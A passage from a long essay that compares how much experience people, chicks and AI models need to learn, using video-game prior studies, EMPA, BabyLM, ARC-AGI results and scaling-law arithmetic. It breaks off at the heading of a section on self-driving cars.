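The goldfish and rats drove vehicles built to suit them, so their practice hours are a poor basis for comparing them with a teenager or a machine. A fair comparison has to hold either the task or the learners' experience fixed. Researchers can give every learner the same task and count how much practice each one needs, but the count then reflects what the learners already knew as well as how well they learn. Or they can give the learners the same experience from the start of life and test them afterwards, so that any difference must come from what was built in. The second design would reveal more about driving, but researchers can't raise a child in a laboratory box, so they have mostly used the first design with people and the second with chicks and machines.

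### A video game without the usual clues

Redrawing a video game can make what people have gained from evolution and childhood much less useful. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, built a game in which a small figure climbs ladders, avoids spikes and a pink monster, collects a key and reaches a door. Players got no instructions and no reward before the end. The researchers then redrew the game to hide particular clues but kept the layout and shortest route the same. A player with no expectations about ladders or keys should therefore have found the versions about equally hard.

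One type of clue was affordances, the actions that a thing's appearance suggests, such as standing on a platform. Each version had 120 players, recruited online, and nobody played more than one. These were the average results:

| Version of the game | Minutes to finish | Deaths | Different game states visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3,011 |
| Ladders that need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 | 5,942 |
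| Meaning hidden: plain blocks replace the pictures | 4.3 | 11.1 | 7,205 |
| Affordances hidden: empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 | 7,031 |
| Meaning reversed: for example, the monster looks like a treat | 6.1 | 13.7 | 9,400 |
| Similarity hidden: affordances hidden, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 | 11,715 |
| Objects hidden: plain blocks sit among many decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 | 12,232 |
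| All these visual clues hidden together | about 20 | about 40 | about nine times the original |

Turning the screen on its side, so that things fell sideways, raised the time to about 3 minutes, as did reversing the arrow keys. Knowing that keys open doors clearly helped, since nearly everyone in the original game reached the key before the door, compared with 42 of the 120 people who saw plain blocks. But players' performance fell more when they could no longer rely on two very general expectations, that distinct objects are worth investigating and that things that look alike behave alike.

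The redrawn games might have been harder to see, so Dubey and colleagues also tested a program that used reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error from rewards. No such program could finish the full game at the time, so they gave it a smaller one. It needed about 4 million actions. Hiding meaning, objects or affordances made no clear difference to that number, but hiding similarity nearly doubled it. The researchers think this was because the program used a convolutional network, which applies the same detectors all over an image and so has a built-in prior to treat similar-looking things alike.

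The 20-minute figure probably understates the difficulty, since many players gave up and the researchers had to raise the pay from $1 to $2.25. Yet even these players learned quickly compared with the program. In a simpler game from the same experiment, people made about 3,000 actions a minute. At that rate, 20 minutes is about 60,000 actions, far below the 4 million that the program needed for an easier game. Some of the remaining gap may reflect people's better learning method. But the players still had other priors, such as knowing that things fall, which key meant "left" and that games can be won. When the researchers also reversed gravity and scrambled the keys, they struggled to finish the game themselves, despite having played an earlier version hundreds of times.

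Priors can also mislead people. In another small game, 30 players saw a princess, assumed she was the goal and went straight to her. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward because it happened upon prizes hidden in the empty space.

### A program that expects objects and goals

If priors explain much of the human lead, giving them to a machine should close much of the gap. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016) had already argued that people learn games quickly by building a model of how each game works and planning with it. A competent human player of the Atari game Frostbite could probably pursue a new goal with little or no more practice. That would be hard for a program that had only learned which action to take in each situation.

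Tsividis, Loula and colleagues turned this idea into a program called EMPA in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (2021). They compared it with 300 people on 90 simple video games. Every object was a plain coloured block, and the colours varied from player to player, so nobody could recognise a key or a monster by its appearance.

EMPA starts by assuming that the world consists of objects, that objects of one class behave alike, and that they affect each other only by touching. Some may move on their own, and some may chase or flee from others. A game ends when the number of objects of some class reaches zero. These assumptions still leave a vast range of possibilities. With only ten classes of object there are more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ possible sets of rules, and EMPA treats them all as equally likely at first. It then updates their probabilities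 with Bayes' rule:

$$p(\theta\mid s,a)\propto p(s\mid\theta,a)\,p(\theta)$$

Here θ is a possible set of rules, *s* is what EMPA has seen happen and *a* is what it has done. A set of rules becomes more probable if it predicted what happened better than its rivals did. For example, if a yellow block disappears when EMPA touches it, sets of rules in which yellow blocks are walls become very unlikely. Because EMPA assumes that a class behaves uniformly, it learns about every yellow block in the game from one touch.

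EMPA also explores deliberately. It looks for pairs of object classes that it has never seen touch and plans how to bring them together, even if that takes many steps. It plans by simulating future moves under the most probable rules and breaking distant goals into nearer ones.

To compare learners, Tsividis and colleagues combined how much of a game each one completed with how fast it did so:

$$\kappa=\frac{\text{levels won}}{\text{levels in the game}}\times\frac{\text{levels won}}{\text{steps taken}}$$

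A player who wins all five levels of a game in 1,000 steps scores 0.005, about 1,600 times the 0.0000032 scored by a player who wins two of the five in 250,000 steps. EMPA's score was within a factor of ten of the human score on 79 of the 90 games. DDQN, a standard reinforcement-learning program, was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games, and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. People and EMPA usually touched a deadly object a handful of times before learning to avoid it, while DDQN typically did so hundreds or thousands of times.

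EMPA relied on its methods of exploring and planning as well as its assumptions about objects. When the researchers made it explore mostly at random, or removed parts of its planner, it failed on many more games. So the useful priors include knowing how to investigate a new situation, which is broader than knowing what a ladder is for.

The comparison favors EMPA in two ways. EMPA received a list of the objects and their positions, so it didn't have to find them in the image. The games were also written in the same language that EMPA used to describe possible rules, which guaranteed that its assumptions suited them. A learner driver with similar advantages would have a running list of everything on the road and a guarantee that the unknown traffic laws follow a familiar format. Tsividis and colleagues accept that the approach might work less well where its assumptions fit less closely. They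 also point out that nobody designed DDQN to learn as fast as possible. Later in 2021, a program called EfficientZero, given no list of objects, beat the human reference score on a typical Atari game after about two hours of play. A large gap between people and one program in 2021 therefore shows little about what machines can do without built-in theories of objects.

### Chicks raised with a single object

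Justin Wood's laboratory at Indiana University controls what chicks see from the beginning of life. Chicks suit this work because they can walk on their first day and don't need a parent, as *Modeling Object Recognition in Newborn Chicks using Deep Neural Networks* (2021) explains. The researchers hatch each chick in darkness and raise it alone in a chamber with screens on two walls. At first, the only object it sees is a virtual one, shown on a screen from a narrow range of angles. Chicks imprint, meaning they become attached to something they see early in life and try to stay near it. The researchers can then show the familiar object from a new angle on one screen and an unfamiliar object on the other, and measure how long the chick spends near each.

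Chicks raised this way can recognise their object from angles they have never seen. A chick that watches one moving object for days receives a huge number of different images of it, so chicks may not be far more efficient than machines, even though machines usually learn object recognition from thousands or millions of labelled images.

*Controlled-rearing studies of newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (2021) describes an experiment that took this into account. The researchers built a virtual copy of the chamber, recorded what a simulated animal would see as it moved around, and trained convolutional networks on those images. The networks could also recognise the object from new angles. When trained on what a chick would see, they largely did not need the large amounts of data that neural networks supposedly require, at least on this task.

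The machines did worse when they had to behave like chicks. For *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition* (2023), researchers put learning programs into virtual bodies in the virtual chamber and rewarded them for satisfying a kind of curiosity. The programs came to prefer the object they were trained with, much like imprinting. But they mostly recognised it only from familiar angles, while almost all the chicks could recognise their object from new ones. The chicks also varied less in what they learned.

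The two results are compatible. The networks in the first experiment only had to learn from images that the researchers had collected, whereas the programs in the second had to decide where to look and what to approach. A chick may inherit good ways of making both decisions. It also hatches with a visual system that spontaneous activity may already have shaped, as happens in ferrets. Both experiments used early machines, and their failures don't show that a better learning method would fail given the same experience.

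Another experiment from the laboratory tested whether chicks learn that objects continue to exist when out of sight. *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence* (2024) describes chicks raised in a virtual world where hidden objects teleported, always disappearing behind one screen and reappearing from behind another. These chicks saw thousands of such events and no normal ones, but they still searched for the object where it had disappeared, just like chicks raised with normal events. If they had learned object permanence from what they saw after hatching, they should have learned the opposite. This is strong evidence that chicks, at least, inherit an expectation about objects.

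### Core knowledge in infants

Elizabeth Spelke, a Harvard psychologist who worked on the teleporting-object experiment, thinks that people also start life with some knowledge of this kind. According to her theory of core knowledge, infants inherit a few systems for representing objects, agents, numbers and space, and later learning builds on them. This list is much shorter than the one massive modularity requires, and it overlaps heavily with what the programmers built into EMPA.

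Infants are too young to be tested on video games, so psychologists infer what they expect from how long they look at things. In 1983, Philip Kellman and Spelke showed four-month-olds a rod moving back and forth behind a block that hid its middle. Once the infants lost interest, the researchers removed the block and showed them either a whole rod or two pieces with a gap between them. The infants looked longer at the two pieces, which suggests they had expected a single rod. According to Dubey and colleagues, infants as young as two months seem to expect objects to move as connected wholes.

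Infants have had time to learn by the age of two months. When other researchers tried a similar experiment with newborns, the newborns looked longer at the whole rod, as though they had seen two separate pieces before. A later team got the opposite result from newborns by making the rod move in jumps. The newborns in the earlier experiment may therefore have failed because they perceived smooth motion poorly rather than because they lacked a concept. Researchers can't raise infants among objects that vanish and reappear elsewhere to test whether their expectations about objects are inherited, so the evidence for inheritance is weaker in people than in chicks.

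Dubey and colleagues noticed that the most important clues in their game correspond to abilities that appear early in infancy. Infants distinguish objects from their surroundings by about two months and begin to group things by similarity at three to five months. They become quick and accurate at recognising individual objects much later, at 18 to 24 months. This fits the idea that later knowledge is built on a few early expectations. But an expectation can appear early because infants inherit it or because they encounter plenty of evidence for it from the first day.

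### Language from a child's share of words

The BabyLM Challenge, an annual competition that began in 2023, bears on Carruthers's claim about grammar because it limits language models to training on roughly the number of words a child might encounter. According to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026), one track allows fewer than 100 million words and another fewer than 10 million, while ordinary large language models typically train on trillions. Many of the tests present two nearly identical sentences, such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks", and check whether the model assigns a higher probability to the grammatical one.

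The winners of the first challenge used a modified version of BERT, an early language model that learns by filling in missing words. On the organisers' tests, it beat some models trained on trillions of words. Many entrants tried to imitate childhood by starting with simple text and moving to harder text, but this seldom helped much. In 2024 the best entry combined filling in missing words with predicting the next word. Entries that used more computing power also tended to score higher, so it was unclear how much of the improvement came from better learning and how much from going over the same text many times. In 2025 the organisers therefore limited entrants to ten passes through the text. They also added a track in which a small model learns by interacting with a larger one.

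The organisers have since moved beyond English. In *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, Gul, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) kept the two word limits and announced a new track for English, Dutch and Chinese. In a separate 2026 competition, described in *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge*, one entrant tried to teach its model the shapes and sounds of Chinese characters, which a child would encounter but ordinary text leaves out.

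These models have no built-in grammar, and engineers use much the same kind of network for images. Their success therefore weakens the claim that learning grammar from this much language requires a mechanism made for grammar. Their success doesn't show that children learn grammar the same way. Only 39% of the text in the first challenge resembled what children hear, according to *BabyBabelLM* (2025), and the rest included sources such as Wikipedia. The models also receive written text in which the words are already separated, while an infant has to find the words in a stream of sound.

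*Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026) raises the deeper problem that, when a model has only as much data as a child gets, what it learns depends heavily on its architecture, its starting values and the method that adjusts them. So a good score may show that engineers have found a helpful prior, much as the programmers did for EMPA. A language test can't establish whether children have anything like that prior.

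### ARC-AGI puzzles as text and as pictures

Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests to hold prior knowledge fixed as well as the task. They are supposed to require only core knowledge, such as ideas about objects, counting and simple geometry. In the first two versions, a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rule might be "keep only the largest shape" or "let everything fall". Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorising old answers helps little.

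For years, machines were bad at this. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) gives the best result in the 2024 competition on the first version, ARC-AGI-1, as 55.5%. A harder version, ARC-AGI-2, appeared in 2025, and the best competition entry that year solved only 24%. But in July 2026, Claude Opus 5 reached 97.5% on the first version and 90.4% on the second, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that the winner of the ARC-AGI-2 competition in December 2026 scored 91.25%.

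It is harder to say how well people do. The ARC Prize Foundation, which organises the test, has given 60% as the average human score on ARC-AGI-2, but *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* points out that it is unclear which puzzles this figure covers. The foundation also says that people can solve every puzzle, but this means only that at least two people solved each one.

Machines struggled with the puzzles early on partly because of the form in which they received them. A language model usually reads a grid as a row of symbols. In a grid 30 squares wide, the square directly below another comes about 30 symbols later, so the model has to infer that the two squares touch, which a person sees immediately. In 2025 researchers at MIT instead treated each puzzle as the task of turning one picture into another. They trained small image models from scratch on ARC data alone, and a combination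 of these models solved about 60% of ARC-AGI-1.

Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (September 2026) describes a model with 75 million adjustable values that keeps track of each square's row and column. Training it on ARC data and producing its answers took just over four hours on one chip. Without general training on internet data, it solved about 76% of the public ARC-AGI-1 test puzzles, but it scored only about 17% on ARC-AGI-2. The grid layout doesn't fully explain the ARC-AGI-1 result, because the model's creators also gave it many altered copies of the training puzzles and had it predict several symbols at once.

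These small models improved when engineers let them represent the grids as two-dimensional, the reverse of what happened to Dubey's players. A person who received the grids as long strings of digits would likewise lose much of the advantage of their visual system. Comparing people and machines on "the same task" can therefore mislead if only one of them gets the task in a form that suits it.

### ARC-AGI games without instructions

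The third version, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026 and is much closer to the experiments of Dubey and Tsividis. The solver plays an unfamiliar game without being told the rules or the goal. The organisers count actions to measure how efficiently players learn. To score a completed level, they divide the human baseline number of actions by the player's number and square the result (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). If the baseline is 10 actions, a machine that takes 20 scores 25% on that level, and one that takes 100 scores 1%.

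Machines improved on this test very quickly. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* explains why one model can have two very different scores. In the standard set-up used in July, GPT-5.6 Sol lost its reasoning after every action. OpenAI's own settings let it keep that reasoning and summarise older material. Later models show similar gaps:

| Model | When reported in 2026 | Standard set-up | With the provider's memory features |
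|---|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | – |

The standard set-up is useful for comparing models on equal terms, but the scores with memory features are arguably fairer for comparing models with people, who don't forget their reasoning after each move. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra with these features used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The organisers had expected people to keep using fewer actions even after machines could finish the games.

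The human baseline is the median number of actions among people who completed the level, so it leaves out those who got stuck. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes tests in San Francisco in which 458 members of the public had one attempt at each game they played. On the 25 games with published results, people made 342 attempts and finished the whole game in 145, or 42%. All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only two out of 14 finished another. momom2, a LessWrong user, called the launch comparison between "100%" for people and under 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", meaning the organisers had chosen the measure to produce a dramatic gap. The accusation is too strong, since the models really were failing, but the 100% did not represent an ordinary person's score. GPT-6 Astra's result is more impressive as a result, because the model beat the typical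 successful player.

The earlier failures often involved prior knowledge that didn't fit the game. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes an analysis of 160 attempts by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in the spring of 2026. The models repeatedly mistook new games for Tetris, Pong or other games they knew from training, then wasted actions on the wrong theory. The people who ran straight to the princess made a similar mistake, though it did them much less harm.

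Some of the improvement came from making models work more like EMPA. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happened and use it to plan. With this help, Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 together reached 99% on the public games, and GPT-5.6 Sol reached 95%. EMPA had received a list of objects and a suitable language for rules, whereas these models had to find the objects in a grid of colours. GPT-6 Astra later developed its own compact notation for tracking objects and rules without such a system.

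It is less certain how far such results extend beyond these games. The format was public while Anthropic was developing Opus 5, so the company could have trained the model on similar puzzles, though there is no evidence that it used the actual test games. The Decoder reports that Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor on Witness, a private set of puzzle games. It understood a game with common rules before making a move, but did worse than the older model when a game combined rules in an unfamiliar way. The ARC-AGI-3 games also have fixed rules and clear endings, and nothing changes until the player moves, whereas traffic keeps moving while a driver decides what to do.

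### Whether evolution or childhood supplied the priors

On these tasks, much of the human advantage came from what people already knew. This fits the inheritance argument, but the game experiments don't show that people inherited this knowledge. Dubey's players had years of experience with other games and with objects such as ladders and keys, and Tsividis and colleagues describe the assumptions behind EMPA as products of evolution, development and culture.

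The teleporting-object experiment was unusual in controlling the animals' visual experience from hatching, and its result favours evolution over learning. However, it tested only one expectation, and chicks are far more mature at birth than human infants. The networks that learned to recognise an object from a chick's visual experience suggest that other abilities could be learned, even in an animal that also inherits some.

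GPT-6 Astra had no evolutionary history or childhood of its own, but it acquired its priors largely by training on material produced by people who had both. Its success shows that engineers can get fast learning in unfamiliar games without recreating evolution, but it doesn't show how people acquired the same ability. Testing younger players would help separate the effects of evolution from those of childhood, but infants who have had little chance to learn about objects are too young to use the arrow keys.

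## How much experience a person and a machine need

Models such as GPT-6 Astra train on far more text than a person hears or reads in a lifetime, and in 2026 two essays drew opposite conclusions from this gap. Patel (2026), in *The sample efficiency black hole*, argued that the usual explanations account for far too little of it, so people must be "on a different scaling curve altogether". Knoche argued that most of it comes from unfair comparisons, and that engineers know roughly how to close much of the rest by using more computation. Steve Byrnes, who debated the essay with Knoche online, agreed that the comparison is hard to make precise but still thought the brain needs much less data than any existing deep-learning method.

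Both essays mention driving, but language is an easier case to check because words can be counted for both learners.

### Counting the words

Patel estimates that people hear and read about 2,000 words an hour. Over 15 waking hours that makes 30,000 words a day, 11 million a year and about 200 million by the age of 18. He estimates that leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At about 1.3 tokens per word, 10 trillion tokens is about 38,000 times as many words as a person takes in by 18, and 100 trillion is about 380,000 times as many.

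Nobody has recorded everything a person hears while growing up, and other estimates vary widely. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) uses 100 million words by age 13, with a range of 50 to 200 million. *Once Upon a Time* (2025) estimates 100 million to 1 billion by the same age, extrapolating from studies of younger children, and *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) cites 350 million for people of college age. Even if a person hears a billion words, 10 trillion tokens is still 7,700 times as much.

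These ratios overstate what a model needs for any one ability, because its training text covers more subjects than any one person studies. The writer Gwern Branwen remarks in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* that even a mediocre language model from 2024 knew about far more subjects than any individual. The BabyLM models learned a good deal of grammar from 100 million words or fewer, so a fair ratio for grammar alone would be much smaller. Nobody has worked out a ratio for everything an educated adult can do with language.

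### Evolution and childhood as pretraining

One explanation for why people need less experience than machines is that evolution already did the equivalent of a model's pretraining. Patel replies that the genome is too small to store anything like a trained model's parameters, the values that training adjusts. He thinks evolution more likely found good settings for the learner and good measures of error, and that people learn the rest in their lifetimes. This is close to the general-learner view, but inheritance could still greatly reduce the data a person needs.

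Knoche agrees that "evolution" explains little until somebody says what it supplied. One candidate is curiosity. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, a player must make a long series of correct moves before receiving any reward, so programs that explored at random usually earned none. Agent57, a DeepMind program, added a reward for reaching unfamiliar situations and beat the standard human score on all 57 games in a common test set. A rule like that would take up little room in a genome. But Agent57 still needed far more play than a person does.

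In another experiment, researchers trained a language model on grids of cells before training it on any text. The cells changed according to a simple rule, chosen at random for each sequence, and the model had to infer the rule to predict the next state. After about 160 million tokens of grid data, the model learned from ordinary text about 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast as one that started from scratch. The grids also worked better as preparation than ten times as much web text. A useful prior for language can therefore be quite abstract, although this gain is tiny compared with the difference between how much experience a model and a person need, which is a factor of thousands.

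Children may learn more from the same amount of experience as they get older. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, analysed parents' reports of the words that 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months could say. He estimated how fast the odds that a child says a given word rise with age. If every hour of listening contributed equally, doubling a child's age would double those odds. In the slowest of his five datasets, the odds rose roughly as the 10.6th power of age, so doubling the age multiplied them by 2^10.6, or about 1,550. At that rate, a word with odds of 1 to 100 at 15 months would have odds of about 15 to 1 at 30 months.

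A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while an older child may pick up "ibex" from one trip to the zoo. Frank did not find word learning speeding up in this way in small language models trained on up to 24 million words of speech to children. Giving a machine as much language as a child hears is evidently not enough to make it learn words as a child does.

His results don't settle what causes the acceleration. Children use the words they know to work out new ones, which would make early childhood a kind of pretraining. But their memory and speed of processing also improve as they grow, and genes may control some of that improvement. The parents' reports also partly reflect how well children can pronounce words.

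### Sight, sound and deafblind people

The word count leaves out everything a child sees, hears and touches. In 2024 LeCun calculated that a four-year-old's eyes had already sent the brain more than 50 times as much data as a large model's training text contained. Knoche thinks he assumed far too much information per nerve fibre, and uses about 12 million bits a second for both eyes together. Over roughly 200 million waking seconds, a 12-year-old would receive

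$$1.2\times10^{7}\times2\times10^{8}=2.4\times10^{15}\ \text{bits}$$

A text collection of 40 trillion tokens, at about 4 bits each, holds 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits. By this count the child has had 15 times more data than the machine.

Much of this visual data is repetitive, however, because a room looks nearly the same from one second to the next. Patel estimates that all the senses together provide only tens or hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood. He and Byrnes also point out that blind and deafblind people are generally as intelligent as anyone else, except at tasks that need the missing sense. Byrnes recalls, without having checked, that vision makes up more than 99% of sensory data. If so, someone blind from birth receives less than 2.4 × 10¹³ bits by age 12, about a seventh of the text collection.

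This is a good argument against explaining human intelligence by the volume of sensory data, but it doesn't show that people could do without any such data. Deafblind people still have touch and movement and can communicate with others, and many lost their sight or hearing after infancy. A small amount of the right experience could matter a great deal. Patel also suggests that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in the equivalent of far fewer than 200 million words, but he gives no count of signs, and a child in a signing family may see as much language as a hearing child hears.

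The argument doesn't apply well to driving, because driving depends on sight. Sixteen years of watching things move may save a teenager many hours of driving practice, even if it helps little with learning grammar.

Children can also choose what to learn, while a language model usually trains on whatever text its engineers supply. In theory, a learner that always picked the most informative example could need far less data. Branwen doubts that children come close to this, since they may watch the same video hundreds of times and often explore a new game almost at random. Perhaps they notice something new on each viewing, but this is still an inefficient way to learn.

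### Practice inside a world model

A learner with a world model can practise without acting in the world. EfficientZero V2, a 2024 successor to the program that learned Atari games in two hours, builds a model of each game and uses it to test a few possible moves before making one. It also revisits old experience with its improved model, so it learns more from the same play.

Across 26 Atari games, with about two hours of play on each, its average score was 2.43 times the human reference and its median was 1.29 times, on a scale where random play counts as zero. According to Knoche, it beat people on 15 of the games but failed badly on others, such as Private Eye, where it scored 100 and the human reference was about 70,000. Many of its failures came in games that required long exploration before any reward, where a person's ideas about keys, clues and doors help most.

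Dreamer 4 (2025) learned a simulation of the video game Minecraft from 2,500 hours of recorded human play. After practising inside the simulation, it could mine diamonds in the real game without having practised there. It did much better than earlier programs that had used 100 times as much data. In another test, the researchers gave it the players' keyboard and mouse actions for only 100 of the 2,500 hours, and it still learned to predict most of the effects of its actions. A teenager learning to drive is in a similar position, having spent years watching from the passenger seat before touching the pedals.

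Byrnes objects that imagined practice still counts. The chess version of DeepMind's AlphaZero learned from about 40 million games against itself. Even if it had needed only 100 of them to learn the rules and could have imagined the rest, Byrnes would still consider the 40 million important for understanding how it learns. He adds that people usually don't pay attention to their surroundings while they are imagining something, so imagined practice replaces real experience instead of adding to it.

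How to count experience depends on the question. An engineer who needs to avoid real crashes cares how few the machine needs in order to learn. Anyone asking whether the brain has a better learning method should count imagined practice for both the person and the machine. People have little time for such practice. Even a learner driver who imagined driving for 16 hours a day over three months would add only about 1,440 hours. One reader suggested that the brain might rehearse unconsciously and much faster than real time, which could make the total larger, but Byrnes thought this implausible.

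Engineers can make a similar trade with text by training a model on it repeatedly. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites a finding that up to four passes are nearly as useful as fresh text, after which the benefit falls quickly. More elaborate methods can gain more from the same text. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) used only 200 million tokens but set no limit on computation. They discouraged memorisation much more strongly than usual and averaged the predictions of separately trained models. The standard method would have needed an estimated 5.17 times as much text to do as well.

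In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) reported a 12.9-fold saving in text over a different baseline, using 100 million tokens, which is less language than a child encounters. They saved many versions of a model during training, taught each new version partly from the one before, and combined their predictions. The full procedure went over the text 960 times. Such results show how little companies had tried to use text efficiently when it was plentiful, but a 5-fold or 13-fold saving leaves most of the gap between machines and people.

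### The size of the brain

Larger networks generally learn more from the same amount of data, and the brain is very large. Patel compares its 100 trillion synapses with roughly 5 trillion parameters in a leading model, which makes the brain 20 times larger if one synapse is equivalent to one parameter. Knoche uses different estimates and gets 15 times. In Knoche's view, evolution favoured a huge network that could learn from little data because lives were short, while AI companies had plenty of text and tried to use less computation.

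Patel replies with a formula from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the work that introduced DeepMind's Chinchilla model. It estimates a language model's loss, or error in predicting the next token:

$$L(N,D)=E+\frac{A}{N^{a}}+\frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain even with unlimited parameters and data. The second term is the extra error from having too few parameters, and the third is the extra error from having too little data.

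Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, so with a fixed budget a larger model has to train on fewer tokens. At the best compromise, a 1% increase in N reduces the error by as much as the matching 1% cut in D raises it. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives this condition by setting the derivative of the loss to zero. It can be written as

$$a\,\frac{A}{N^{a}}=b\,\frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

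The size term is therefore b/a times the data term, and the two together equal (1 + b/a) × B/Dᵇ. With unlimited parameters the size term vanishes. The data term can then grow to the old total without raising the loss, so a smaller amount of data, D′, is enough:

$$\frac{B}{D'^{\,b}}=\left(1+\frac{b}{a}\right)\frac{B}{D^{b}}\quad\Rightarrow\quad\frac{D}{D'}=\left(1+\frac{b}{a}\right)^{1/b}$$

With the Chinchilla values a = 0.34 and b = 0.28, this is 1.82 raised to the power 3.57, or about 8.5. Patel rounds it to ten. The same reasoning gives the saving for any finite increase in size:

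| Increase in parameters | Reduction in data for the same loss |
|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.7 times |
| 20 times | 4.5 times |
| 100 times | 6.0 times |
| 1,000 times | 7.3 times |
| Unlimited | 8.5 times |

A model 20 times larger, which is Patel's estimate for the brain, would thus need between a fifth and a quarter of the data, far more than one part in 7,700.

Patel says other constants wouldn't change the nature of the result, which is true if the constants are similar. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the formula to different text and got 0.353 for both exponents, which puts the limit at about 7. But the limit rises steeply as b falls, and would be about 1,000 if both exponents were 0.1.

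The limit also depends on how much text the starting model was trained on. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that companies often train small models on far more text than is compute-optimal for their size, because small models are cheaper to run. For a model trained on 100 times the compute-optimal amount, the Chinchilla values give a limit of about 140 instead of 8.5. Size could then explain more of the gap than Patel allows, though still not most of it.

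The formula was also fitted to experiments whose conditions were far from those of a brain. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), which re-examined the original fit, gives their range as 70 million to 16 billion parameters and 5 to 500 billion tokens. Applying the formula to a child's 200 million words and an unlimited number of parameters means extrapolating far below the tested range of data and far above the tested range of parameters. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula's predictions got worse the further it extrapolated to larger amounts of computation.

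The formula's form may also be wrong. It assumes that the errors from limited model size and limited data add up, but *Skaling* (2026) got better predictions in most tests from a formula in which the two interact. Such laws also traditionally describe a single pass through fresh text, according to *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026). When Kim and colleagues tuned their models for repeated passes, the size exponent was 1.02 instead of 0.34, which means that better training had changed how much a larger model helped.

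People are also not trying to minimise this kind of loss. Branwen notes that even GPT-2, a small model from 2019, seems to predict the next token better than people do, although people understand far more of what they read. Having the same loss is therefore a poor definition of having the same ability in a person and a model. The children Frank studied are another reason for doubt, because they got increasing returns from experience while his models followed the usual scaling pattern.

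Branwen speculates that an extremely large network trained aggressively on a small, varied set of data might perform badly for a long time and then suddenly generalise as people do. Testing that would take models with trillions of parameters. For now, the derivation gives good reason to think that enlarging current models won't by itself let them learn from as little data as a child does. It doesn't settle whether brain size explains human learning, because nobody knows what formula a brain follows. Byrnes accepts that "the brain is a gigantic language model" is coherent, but rejects it because brains keep learning throughout life and their circuits look nothing like a transformer's.

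### Learning from a prompt and adding a skill

After pretraining, a language model may need very few examples. Knoche points out that it can often pick up an unfamiliar notation from one example in its prompt, or use a new programming tool after reading the instructions once. The examples alter the calculations it performs on the rest of the prompt, but not its parameters. Knoche compares this to a child learning the word "zebra", which is easy because the child can already tell animals apart and notice stripes.

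Frank notes that language models typically become able to learn from a prompt only after training on far more text than a child receives. What a model learns from a prompt is also temporary unless someone saves it or trains it into the parameters, whereas a teenager who has learned to drive retains the skill without rereading the lessons.

Patel replies that pretrained models still need a great deal of data to master each skill. He describes companies hiring specialists just to convert old documents into polished Word files, and says that each skill takes at least hundreds of experts to write examples, explain their reasoning and draw up marking schemes. A model may then attempt every practice task hundreds or thousands of times, whereas an educated person can learn another programming language without 100 professors.

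This is a better objection than the raw word count because it compares two learners who have both already had a general education. But Patel's evidence comes mostly from job advertisements and the revenue of data companies. It shows what AI companies buy when they want a reliable product, which may be much more than a model needs. When Kim and colleagues gave a pretrained model further training in mathematics, repeated passes and averaging with 4 billion tokens produced better results than the usual single pass through 73 billion.

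Machines may need so much experience partly because they get poor feedback. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) estimates that a model late in pretraining can gain about 3 bits of information from each token. In reinforcement learning on a long problem, it may generate 10,000 tokens or more and then learn only whether the answer was right, which is at most one bit. That is at least 30,000 times less information per token, although knowing that an answer was right may be worth more than knowing the next word of a careless online comment. A driving instructor gives more detailed feedback during the journey, such as telling the learner to brake earlier because the road is wet, and the learner can use that advice on every wet road afterwards.

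## What self-driving cars show

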